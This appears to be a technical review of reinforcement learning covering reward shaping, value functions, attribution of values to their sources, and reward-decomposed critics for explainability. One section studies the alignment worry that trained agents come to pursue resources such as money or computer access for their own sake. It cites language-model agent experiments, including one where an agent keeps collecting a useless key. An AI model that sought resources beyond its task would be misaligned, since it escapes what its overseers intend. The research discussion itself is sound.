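Designers have a good reason to reward progress, which is that agents learn faster if they don't have to wait until the end for a signal. The practice is called reward shaping, and there is a safe way to do it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can add a reward for each move from s to s′ of the form

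added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (the potential) is any function of the state, with a value of zero once the episode ends. The best policies stay the same. If the designer uses V as the potential, the rewards in the corridor become:

| Step | Original reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| M to G | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Out of G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
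| Waiting at G | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Back from M to S | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |

From G, leaving at once now has a return of 0 and waiting forever has a return of −0.1 × 10 = −1, so the agent should leave. The difference between the two returns is 1, as it was before the designer added anything.

The trick works because shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Arriving in G adds γΦ(G), and the next step subtracts Φ(G). The return discounts that next step by one more factor of γ, so the two terms cancel. The same happens for every state after the first, so shaping changes the return from a starting state s by exactly −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. Since this change is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies stays the same.

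Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the best policies. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based. Marklund and colleagues recount a failure from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which an agent earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to collect reward by circling the goal at varying distances, without having to reach it. With a potential-based reward, it would have lost by riding away what it had gained by riding closer.

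Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an unshaped agent that starts with the potential added to its Q-values. So the designer's hint acts as a first guess, and experience corrects it if it is wrong. Experience can't correct the hint when the designer gives V(s) as a reward at every step.

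When V is the potential, the total reward for a step is r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the TD error, and its average for an action is the action's advantage. An agent can therefore use the advantages of the best policy as rewards and still learn the best policy, even though using the values as rewards can lead to the worst one. Marklund and colleagues point out that this holds only for the exact advantages. In experiments by Knox and colleagues in 2024, agents that maximised a learned approximation did poorly. Errors in a learned advantage need not cancel out over successive steps the way a wrong potential does.

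### Do agents come to pursue the means for its own sake?

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expect trained agents to develop attachments like this even if the reward function is correct. An agent that often needs money or access to a computer to earn reward would learn to value having them. Since the stored value doesn't include the reason they were valuable, the agent might go on seeking them after they stop being useful.

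Proponents give different reasons why this would happen. On one account, an agent has too little computation to think a long plan through to the end each time it acts, so it needs something that makes the next step attractive by itself. Others compare it to growing up. An agent starts with a few goals and finds strategies for reaching them, then builds further strategies on those. After a while, replacing an early strategy would disrupt everything that depends on it. A third account distinguishes the states an agent tries to reach from the measure that training uses to score it. During training, the measure can be used to correct which states the agent tries to reach, but when training stops, the agent keeps whatever targets it has.

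The first step of the argument, that intermediate states gain value without any record of why, follows from the TD update. The second is that the agent keeps pursuing such a state after the reason is gone. Sarsa(λ) did this in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, but only until new experience reached the relevant states, so the stale value is a temporary error for an agent that keeps learning. The third is that the agent treats the state as an end and gives up reward to stay in it. The agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* did give up game reward, but its reward function was faulty and it was maximising the reward it actually received, so it is not evidence that the same thing happens when the reward function is correct.

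Experiments with language models bear on the argument less directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models value situations for what they lead to. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two outcomes. In one scenario, the first situation leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The preferences of more capable models fitted this pattern better. But we can't tell from a good fit whether a model works out a situation's worth from its consequences or has simply stored it, since both would give the same numbers.

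*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing for a means without a purpose. A language-model agent in a grid had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it succeeded every time. When the experimenters removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In a version with two paths, the agent favoured the one with the key and picked the key up 67.3% of the time. This looks like the predicted behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent gave the key a high value because of earlier rewards. The behaviour could have a simpler cause, such as training text about games in which keys are worth collecting.

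One reply to the argument is that the agent may store the reason somewhere else. Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. Someone going down to the cellar for jam may not think about jam on every stair, but they know why they are going, and they turn back if they hear that it has run out. An agent whose values depend on a world model could do the same, even though each value is still a single number.

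The results of Wan and colleagues only partly support this reply. They tested three simple agents with world models on the grid where the reward drops from 4 to 1. The first agent predicted one step ahead and kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen states, including states it hadn't visited for a while. It correctly switched to the second place. The second agent had the same kind of model but recalculated only the value of the state it was in, so the lower reward never affected its values for states outside the zone. The third recalculated random states but predicted two steps ahead. It had learned its predictions while it was still heading for the first place, and outside the zone they were still based on that behavior. The second and third agents mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing, which was worse than Sarsa(λ).

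PlaNet and DreamerV2, two neural-network agents with world models, failed a version of the test with a simulated robot arm. Both learn from a store of past experience. When the experimenters kept the old experience, DreamerV2's model went on predicting too much reward at the first place, and when they cleared it, the model forgot the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet behaved similarly. So an agent with a world model can still act on a value after the reason for it has gone. These failures date from 2022 and aren't inevitable. Wan and colleagues got a simpler agent to adapt almost perfectly, and *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old experience only locally.

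Another reply is that long-range planning may hardly use the value function. The world model might estimate which plan best serves a distant goal, while the value function only makes this kind of careful thinking attractive. In that case, the values of intermediate states wouldn't decide which plan the agent follows. Critics answer that something must still make the distant goal attractive, and that only past rewards can do this. If an agent decided to maximise the number of blue doors in the world, and nothing connected blue doors to reward, the goal wouldn't motivate it to do anything. None of the experiments above tests this disagreement, which is about how a capable planner would work.

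Some researchers also doubt that there is a clear line between means and ends, and they compare goals to genes. The genes that plants use for photosynthesis have barely changed over a very long time because they came early and so much now depends on them that most changes would be fatal. This stability could make it look as if evolution preserves them for their own sake. A person's oldest goals might likewise look like ends because they came early and so much now depends on them.

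Defenders of the distinction reply that means depend on beliefs in a way that ends don't. Someone who runs only for their health will stop if they become convinced it does them no good, while someone who enjoys running will carry on. This test is hard to apply to the agent in the food corridor. It keeps walking after food has stopped counting, as if the walk were an end, but gives up after five walks, as if the walk were a means. It has no belief about the corridor's purpose that anyone could change. Some researchers therefore reserve the two terms for agents that make plans, in which case the corridor agent pursues M neither as a means nor as an end.

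## Can the source be worked out from a trained value function?

The corridor agent stores no reason for walking to M, but someone who examines it after training may still find one. The values alone aren't enough. If the observer also knows the rewards and where the policy leads, they can calculate which rewards each value should come from. To find out which experiences produced the stored numbers, they also need a record of the training.

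### What the values alone leave open

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that it is impossible to recover the outcomes an agent is aiming for from its Q-values after ordinary training. Their proof uses a small task without discounting. The agent starts in s₀, moves up to s₁ or down to s₂ for no reward, and then takes one last action:

| State | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
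|---|---|---|
| s₀ | go to s₁, reward 0 | go to s₂, reward 0 |
| s₁ | end, reward 2 | end, reward 1 |
| s₂ | end, reward 1 | end, reward 2 |

The best possible return from s₀ is 2, and the agent can get it by either route. V(s₀) is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show which route the agent will take. The theorem rules out this kind of explanation in any task with more than one optimal policy. Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent has to collect the missing information during training.

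The source can be impossible to identify even when the two routes aren't tied. If we raise one of the 2s to 2.1, there is only one best policy and the theorem no longer applies, but someone who knows only that V(s₀) is 2.1 still can't tell where that value comes from. The food corridor and the mixed corridor are a stronger case, because each has a single policy and a single route, and their entire tables of values match.

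The tie also matters less if the observer knows where each action leads and what reward it gives. Q(s₀,a₀) is 2, action a₀ leads to s₁, and the best action there gives a reward of 2, so that Q-value has only one possible source. The observer then only needs to know which action the agent takes in s₀, and can determine this from the program's rule for breaking ties. Many programs take the first action in a fixed list. So the theorem holds for the values alone, but it doesn't rule out every analysis after training.

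### Adding the rewards and the transitions

An observer who also knows the expected rewards r and the policy's transition probabilities P can calculate the successor matrix, which Pitis used for source traces, and with it the policy's true values:

V = Mr, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹

(M here does not refer to the corridor's middle state.) The inverse exists if γ is below 1, or if γ is 1 and every episode is sure to end. M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s. Multiplying it by the reward there, r(s′), gives the share of V(s) that comes from s′.

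For example, suppose the corridor forks after the middle state. The agent goes to G with probability 0.8 and to a new state, W, with probability 0.2. Leaving G gives 1 unit of food, and leaving W gives 2 units of water. With γ = 0.9, the value of S breaks down as follows.

| Place | Expected discounted visits from S | Reward on leaving | Share of V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle state | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
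| G | 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648 | 1 (food) | 0.648 |
| W | 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.162 | 2 (water) | 0.324 |
| Total | | | 0.972 |

A third of the value comes from water, although the agent reaches it on only one walk in five.

Here the observer can tell the type of reward from where it occurs. In the mixed corridor, where food and water come on the same step, the observer would need separate lists of food rewards and water rewards.

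The observer can also split the value by time, because the successor matrix is itself a sum:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

The first term is the reward on the next step, the second is the reward on the step after that, and so on. Near and distant visits that can't be told apart in a single entry of M therefore appear in different terms.

In Yau and colleagues' task, the two tied policies each have their own P and M, but both give V(s₀) = 2. The observer therefore can't work out M from the values and has to get it some other way.

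### What rewards does a learned value imply?

V = Mr gives the true value of a policy, but an agent's learned value may be wrong. To check it, the observer can run the equation backwards:

implied rewards = V − γPV

These are the rewards that would make the learned values exactly right. If they differ from the real rewards, the learned values are based on rewards that the environment doesn't give.

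The food corridor after food stops counting is a useful test, because every real reward is then zero. Applying the formula to the agent's values after each walk gives:

| Walks since the change | Implied reward at S | Implied reward at the middle state | Implied reward at G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.125 |

Before the first walk, the values imply a reward of 1 on leaving G, which is where the food used to count. After two walks, they also imply rewards on leaving S and the middle state, though neither has ever given any. The three implied rewards, once discounted, add up to the stored value of S, which is still 0.81: 0.203 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.81. The comparison therefore still shows that the value is unsupported, but it no longer identifies the reward that the value originally came from.

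The real reward minus the implied reward is r + γPV − V, which is the average TD error on leaving the state. An observer who doesn't know P can estimate this difference by letting the agent act and averaging its TD errors without updating anything. The same test works on values that are too high for other reasons, such as training errors.

The real rewards are necessary here because any table of values, even a random one, implies some set of rewards. The implied rewards also don't distinguish food from water, since they are 1 at G in both of the original corridors.

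### The source of a value and its history

An observer who knows P and r can work out which rewards the policy will collect, but not how the stored estimate came about. With α = 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 for G could have started at zero and risen after one walk with food, or after a walk without food followed by one with it. Someone could also have set the estimate to 0.5 before training began.

More training makes a value function's history harder to recover. Under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's proof, Q-learning converges to the same Q-values regardless of its starting values or the order of its experiences, so a fully trained table can't reveal either.

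In a large task, nobody can write out P and M for every state, so researchers have developed methods that estimate parts of the answer. Some estimate future rewards, others identify the parts of the input that the value depends on, and others identify the training experiences that shaped it.

### Which reward, and when?

The simplest way to find the rewards ahead is forward simulation. The observer sets a simulator to the state, has the agent take the action and then follow its policy, and records each reward with its type and time. Averaging over many runs estimates the terms of the sum above without writing out P.

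Van der Waa and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2018 that compares the most likely future under the agent's policy with the most likely future under a policy the user expected. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that a single most likely future can leave out much of what might happen, and that the method needs a complete model of the environment. Averaging over runs addresses the first objection but not the second.

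Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use simulation to split a Q-value by both reward type and time. They tested this on an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. It must keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels, and it loses reward for errors in either level and for abrupt changes to the pumps. A language model rewrites the program's reward function to return these parts separately, and the simulator records when each part arrives. In one case, the breakdown suggested that the agent first worked on the level in the second tank and later reduced both errors together.

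This method requires a simulator and the reward function's code, but it doesn't require retraining the agent. Kim and colleagues report that their best language model chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. That figure measures how well the system interprets questions, not how accurate the breakdown is.

A simulation also shows what the policy will earn, which can differ from what the agent's value function predicts. Yau and colleagues found such a difference in blackjack by comparing simulations with a map of expected future states that the agent learned alongside its Q-values. One agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past hands, overestimated the chance of going over 21 if it drew another card, so it stopped drawing too early. A simulation would not reveal this overestimate because it deals the cards at their true odds.

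When there is no simulator, the observer can learn the breakdown from experience. Ruggeri and colleagues' temporal policy decomposition learns a separate value for each horizon under a finished policy, meaning the reward expected within one step, within two steps, and so on. Each horizon's estimate bootstraps from the next state's estimate for a horizon one step shorter. In the food corridor, the value of S is 0 within one or two steps and 0.81 within three. The increase of 0.81 is 0.9² × 1, so the agent expects a reward of 1 on the third step.

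The method can predict events as well as rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to pick up a passenger and drop them off without running out of fuel. Each move used one unit of fuel, and one move in ten failed because of traffic. From one starting position with 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi picking up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and dropping them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they showed it refueling first and picking up the passenger only from about step 18. The Q-value of the chosen action would not have shown this change of plan.

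Ruggeri and colleagues call these predictions reliable after comparing them with exact probabilities calculated from the rules of the task. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every type of event, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.024 in a probability. But the largest error in a run averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, depending on the type of event. For actions it did not choose, that average was 0.78 for one type of event. A user who asks why the taxi didn't do something else could therefore occasionally get a badly wrong answer.

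Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, change the value function itself. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has one of 3.52. The two numbers are close, but the rewards arrive quite differently:

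| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Their method, temporal reward decomposition, trains a network to output a row like this for each action instead of the total. The final entry covers all rewards after the last listed step. The first entry learns from the reward just received, and each later entry learns from the entry before it in the next state's row, discounted once. Training the network only on the total did not produce the right rows, as expected, since many rows add up to the same total.

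Towers and colleagues applied this to existing agents for three Atari games. They trained a new network on the old agent's stored experience and then let it play for another 4 million steps, with a penalty for departing from the old agent's choices. The new agents outscored the old ones in *Breakout* (399 to 387), *Space Invaders* (1,444 to 1,324) and *Ms. Pacman* (2,756 to 2,433). Training took about seven hours per agent on one graphics processor and ran about 10% slower than ordinary training.

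In one *Space Invaders* scene, the new agent predicted a reward roughly every eight or nine steps. It predicted the timing of the first two with confidence, but its predictions for the next two were spread over several steps.

But these rows describe the new network, not the old one. Towers and colleagues checked that the new network's total Q-values came close to the old agent's, but matching totals don't guarantee that the old agent's values were based on the same rewards. Temporal policy decomposition has a similar limit, because it learns what follows from the policy's actions without examining the agent's own Q-values. Both methods can explain what an agent is likely to get, but they can't prove what an existing value function had learned to predict.

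### Which input?

Saliency maps are a way to examine the network itself. They highlight the parts of the input, such as regions of a game screen, that most affect its output. One method adds noise to a small region and measures how much the output changes, which requires only running the network on altered inputs. Another, GradCAM, calculates how strongly the features in one layer of the network influence the output, which requires access to the network's internal calculations.

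If the output is a single value, the map covers all future rewards at once. Towers and colleagues' network predicts each future reward separately, so they could make a map for each one. In a *Breakout* scene, the prediction for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. This makes sense, because the ball determines which brick breaks next and the remaining bricks determine which rewards are left.

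A saliency map of an ordinary critic can't recover the type of reward. Suppose two identical networks learn values from the agent's position, one in the food corridor and one in the mixed corridor. They receive the same inputs and total rewards, so they end up with the same weights and saliency maps. Yau and colleagues point out more generally that such methods show which features of the present situation lead to an action, but not what the agent expects the action to achieve.

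A map of the actor network explains how the agent chooses its actions, but doesn't show what its critic's values depend on. Kim and colleagues, for example, applied a related method, DeepSHAP, to the actor to measure how much each water level affected the pumps. They found that one pump responded mainly to the error in the second tank and the other to the error in the first.

### Which experiences?

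A researcher with a complete training log can work out the history of a value table exactly. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* for a Q-learning agent driving a simulated car. Their log contained every transition, reward and learning rate, so they could start from the same initial table and repeat all the updates to get the same Q-values, or leave some out and see what changed.

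Irfan and colleagues concentrated on bad experiences, such as leaving the road or driving too close to a pedestrian. In one case, the trained agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight ahead with the throttle on. Its Q-value for steering left was 6.14 higher than for driving straight. In training episode 435, driving straight from the same state had taken the car off the road. Without that experience, the Q-value for driving straight was higher by 1.49. When they kept the experience but removed its penalty of 100, the Q-value for steering left was higher by only 0.48. Most of the preference therefore came from the penalty, and some came from the episode ending there.

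They ran the same kind of search on 47 decisions. Each was taken shortly before the failure of a policy replayed without the bad experiences or without their penalties. For 46 of the decisions, changing a small group of bad experiences made the trained agent choose the failing policy's action. A single experience was enough for 25 of the 47. In 15 of the 46 groups, the experiences had happened in the state that the action led to, so bootstrapping had carried their effect back. The search covered only the decision's state and the states that the two actions led to, so it could not find influences from further away.

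Some of these results may be less impressive than they look. In the full driving task, the two best actions often had almost equal Q-values, with a median gap of 0.009, so a small edit could easily reverse the choice. For 26 of the decisions, the log also contained unpenalised experiences of the rejected action in the same state, and even removing those changed the choice in 6 cases. The replay also keeps every other experience fixed, whereas an agent that had never left the road in episode 435 might have explored differently afterwards.

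Exact replay works for a table because each update changes a single entry. In a neural network, each update changes weights that many states share, so leaving out one experience means retraining the whole network. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* that doing this for every experience of a simulated humanoid robot would take 462 days.

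Their alternative took less than two days. They assign each experience a random selection of about half the network's weights and switch those weights off whenever the network learns from that experience. To estimate what the network would be like without the experience, they run it using only the weights that were switched off. They tested whether this made the network's value prediction for that experience worse, as it should. It did more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test checks only the direction of the effect, not its size. The method also has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't explain an agent already trained in the ordinary way.

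*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) gives exact formulas for how much removing an observation would change the estimate of a policy's value. The formulas apply to some simpler estimators that use stored data. The paper uses them on intensive care records to find the observations whose removal would change the estimate most, so that medical experts can judge whether those observations are trustworthy. This requires the original data, but not retraining for each observation.

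Two further methods apply to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor–critic method that alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) look at one such round at a time. They compare the change that a single experience makes to the network's weights with the change that would make a given action more likely or raise the return. If the two changes point in the same direction, the experience helped. The comparison requires the experiences from that round and saved copies of the network.

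In *FrozenLake*, a small grid task, the most harmful experiences tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. Often the estimate was positive for an action that repeated trials showed to be worse than average, or negative for one that was better. Some of the damage to the policy therefore came from the agent misjudging its actions.

An experience can also have effects long after its own round, because it changes the policy and therefore what the agent experiences next. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows these effects across rounds. It found that in a simulated moon landing, some experiences of steadying the craft looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run.

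Liu and colleagues then tested their estimates by removing groups of experiences and retraining over two consecutive rounds. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one simulated robot and 0.22 for another, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later effects. A perfect ranking would score 1, so the estimates are still a poor guide to which experiences mattered. They also concern the effect on the policy, so an experience could change the critic's values considerably and still rank low if the policy hardly changed.

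## How can a value function keep track of its sources, and what does that cost?

An agent has to store more than one number per state to keep track of a value's sources. A decomposed critic stores one for each type of reward, and these add up to the ordinary value. Other designs store one for each place the agent might visit. An agent can learn either kind with the TD rule. Both kinds use more memory, make learning harder for neural networks, and require the designer to make some choices before training.

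### One value for each type of reward

Suppose that the reward on each step is a weighted sum of k components:

r = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

In the mixed corridor, where the step out of G gives 0.6 units of food and 0.4 units of water, R₁ is the amount of food, R₂ is the amount of water and both weights are 1. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the expected return from component i alone. The total then splits in the same way as the reward:

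Q(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)]

= w₁E[Σₜ γᵗR₁] + w₂E[Σₜ γᵗR₂] + …

= w₁Q₁(s,a) + w₂Q₂(s,a) + …

Here t counts the steps and E is the average over all possible outcomes under the policy. The second line follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this for any finite number of components. Each component can be a complicated function of the state, as long as the components add up to the reward. All the Qᵢ must also use the same policy and discount factor.

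To learn the components, the agent runs one TD update for each:

Qᵢ(s,a) ← Qᵢ(s,a) + α[Rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a\*) − Qᵢ(s,a)]

where a\* is the action with the largest total value in the next state. The agent works out a\* once and uses it for every component.

In the mixed corridor with α = 0.5, after four walks, the value of S is 0.152 for food and 0.101 for water. These add up to 0.253, the value a scalar critic has after the same walks. The two parts eventually settle at their true values, 0.486 and 0.324, which add up to 0.81.

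The weights are kept separate from the stored values, so the designer can change them without retraining. Suppose the agent can also leave S by a side exit for an unrelated reward of 0.5. At first it walks on, because the value of walking on is 0.81. If the designer then sets the weight for food to 0, that value drops to 0.324, and the agent takes the side exit on its next visit to S.

### Why the components must share the next action

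If each component of the value function is updated using the next action that is best for that component, the components can add up to more than the agent can get. Suppose the agent comes to a fork where the left exit gives 1 unit of food, the right exit gives 1 unit of water, and either one ends the episode. The food and water components would each be 1 at the fork, for a total of 2, but the agent can take only one exit and get 1 unit.

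| Component | Left | Right | Its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the fork, the separate maxima for food and water add up to 2, but the agent can get only 1. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, the total should be 0.9, but the separate maxima give 1.8.

The mistake can stop the agent from ever choosing an exit. Suppose the agent can wait at the fork for no reward. The food component gives waiting a value of 0.9 because its estimate assumes the agent will go left next, and the water component also gives it 0.9 because its estimate assumes the agent will go right. Waiting therefore has a total value of 1.8 and each exit has a total of 1, so the agent waits forever.

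Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call such a state an attractor in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. At a fork with two equal rewards, the agent gets stuck whenever γ is above 0.5. It strictly prefers to wait, so adding randomness doesn't help. Laroche et al. compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but a coin toss would save the donkey because its two options are tied.

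In another of their examples, an agent stands beside a wall with a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With γ = 0.9, walking into the wall has a total of 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 and a step towards a fruit has a total of 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

Laroche and colleagues also saw this in *Pac-Boy*, a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts, using one component per fruit position. With γ = 0.9 and a separate maximum for each component, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made it play almost perfectly, but it could no longer detect distant fruits once the experimenters added noise to the rewards. When the components shared a next action, the player did almost as well at γ = 0.9 and coped much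 better with noise.

This is another way an agent can get stuck at a means. The agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* had a faulty reward function. At the fork, the rewards are correct, but the agent adds up its values incorrectly.

Sharing the next action also means that the components describe the policy the agent learned under the old weights, not the one it would learn under new ones. Changing the weights can therefore lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose the right exit gives only 0.8 units of water, and the state before the fork has a side exit worth 0.5. The agent learns to go left for food, so the state before the fork has a value of 0.9 for food and 0 for water. If the designer then sets the weight on food to 0, going forward appears to be worth nothing and the agent takes the side exit, even though going forward and turning right would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. MacGlashan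 and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

### From Q-decomposition to explanations

The idea of separate values is older than the interest in explaining agents. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent reports its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. If the subagents learn with Sarsa, the whole agent reaches the best overall policy, because every subagent updates towards its value for the action the agent takes next. If they use Q-learning instead, each subagent updates as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that subagent alone, which makes the overall policy worse.

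van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that loss on purpose. They wanted value functions that were easier to learn, even if the resulting policy was only good and not the best. A component that depends on one fruit can ignore all the other fruits. They tested separate maxima, and also components that assume the agent will move at random from the next step on. Because all the components then share one policy, they add up exactly to the total value of moving at random.

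In a 10 × 10 grid with five fruits to collect, their agent clearly outperformed an ordinary deep Q-network of the same design. The version that did best chose each action as if every later move would be random, an approach that often works for finding a way around a grid.

Their agent for the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* also assumed that later moves would be random. It learned close to 1,800 value functions, one for reaching each position on the game's four maps. To value a pellet, it multiplied the value of reaching the pellet's position by the pellet's 10 points. It did the same with other objects, using negative numbers for ghosts, and added up the results. The agent scored 25,304 from the normal start and 23,770 from random starting points. A human player scored 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier agents had reached 6,673 and 2,251.

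This agent kept track of each value's type and place, but the values were a misleading record of its plans because they were calculated as if it would move at random. This assumption also made the agent too cautious. A random walk near a ghost is likely to run into it, so when only a few pellets were left, the negative value of the ghosts outweighed the value of the pellets, and the agent struggled to finish the level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the values of pellets and other prizes, but the total then no longer corresponded to an expected number of points.

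Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, wanted components that were accurate enough to explain an agent's choices. They used the shared next action and proved that, in a table, each component converges to its true value under the best overall policy. The conditions are the ones Watkins and Dayan needed for ordinary Q-learning. (RD², a 2020 method by Lin and colleagues, shares the next action too, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out.)

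They compared this with separate maxima in a small grid that contains gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Taking the treasure ends the episode. The agent with separate maxima reached the cell right below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Its treasure component predicted the treasure whichever way the agent went, and its gold component predicted gold as long as the agent didn't end the episode, so walking into the wall seemed to lead to both. In a simulated moon landing, the same method produced an agent that favored crashing, because its separate components predicted that a crash would avoid later penalties for fuel and speed.

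To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the second action's components from the first's. With many components the list of differences gets long, so they also look for the shortest sufficient explanation. Suppose the chosen action is ahead by 6 on food, 3 on water and 1 on warmth, and behind by 4 on fuel and 3 on time. Its disadvantages add up to 7. Food alone doesn't outweigh them, but food and water together do, with 9, so warmth can be left out. To show that water is needed, they also list enough disadvantages to outweigh food alone, here both fuel and time.

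Their moon lander with a shared next action landed safely. Surprisingly, its value components showed that its choices near the landing pad depended almost entirely on the extra rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, which the designers had added to guide learning. The real penalty for crashing hardly mattered. They could not have seen this imbalance with a scalar critic.

### Decomposed critics in actor–critic training

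MacGlashan and colleagues extended the idea to actor–critic methods, which suit robots with continuous movements. The critic network has one output per component, each output learns from its own reward, and the actor trains on the weighted sum of the outputs. The team applied this to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that also rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied, and treated that bonus as one more component.

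In theory, splitting the value into components doesn't change the policy, but MacGlashan and colleagues' first version did significantly worse than ordinary SAC. One cause was how it applied SAC's safeguard against overestimation, which is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. If one critic predicts 0.5 for food and 0.5 for water, and the other predicts 0.7 and 0.2, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9, so SAC would use 0.9. Taking the lower number for each component separately gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which neither critic predicted. They corrected this by taking all the components from the critic with the lower total.

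The other cause was that the components share a network, so a change that improves the prediction for one can make another worse. MacGlashan and colleagues addressed this with an existing training method that favours the component with the least improvement at each step. With both corrections, the decomposed version slightly outperformed ordinary SAC across eight simulated tasks, though its scores varied more. The gain came partly from one task, a two-legged robot on an obstacle course, and the researchers make no strong claim about when to expect an improvement.

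They also point out that a large component doesn't necessarily affect the agent's choices. If both exits from a room give 5 units of water and the left one also gives 1 unit of food, most of the value of going left comes from water, but the agent goes left for the food. They therefore measure a component's influence by how much the agent's preferred action would change without it.

This measure helped them find a fault in the obstacle-course robot's training. Early on, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. They reduced the penalty's starting weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made more progress early in training.

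In the moon-landing simulator, the component for a successful landing predicted poorly after touchdown. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between, so they didn't indicate how close the reward was. Adding a timer to the observations improved the predictions. The problem would have been harder to spot from the total value alone, because the other components were predicting correctly.

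Some more recent work splits values into components without training a decomposed critic. TalkToAgent, for example, does this by simulation after training, which avoids the competition between components but doesn't examine the agent's own critic.

### Do the parts help people understand an agent?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested decomposed values on 124 people at Oregon State University who had no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. Its values had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

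One group of participants saw only the game. A second group also saw bars showing the agent's six predicted rewards for each action, a third saw saliency maps of the objects that most affected the predictions, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At each of 14 decisions, participants first guessed what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

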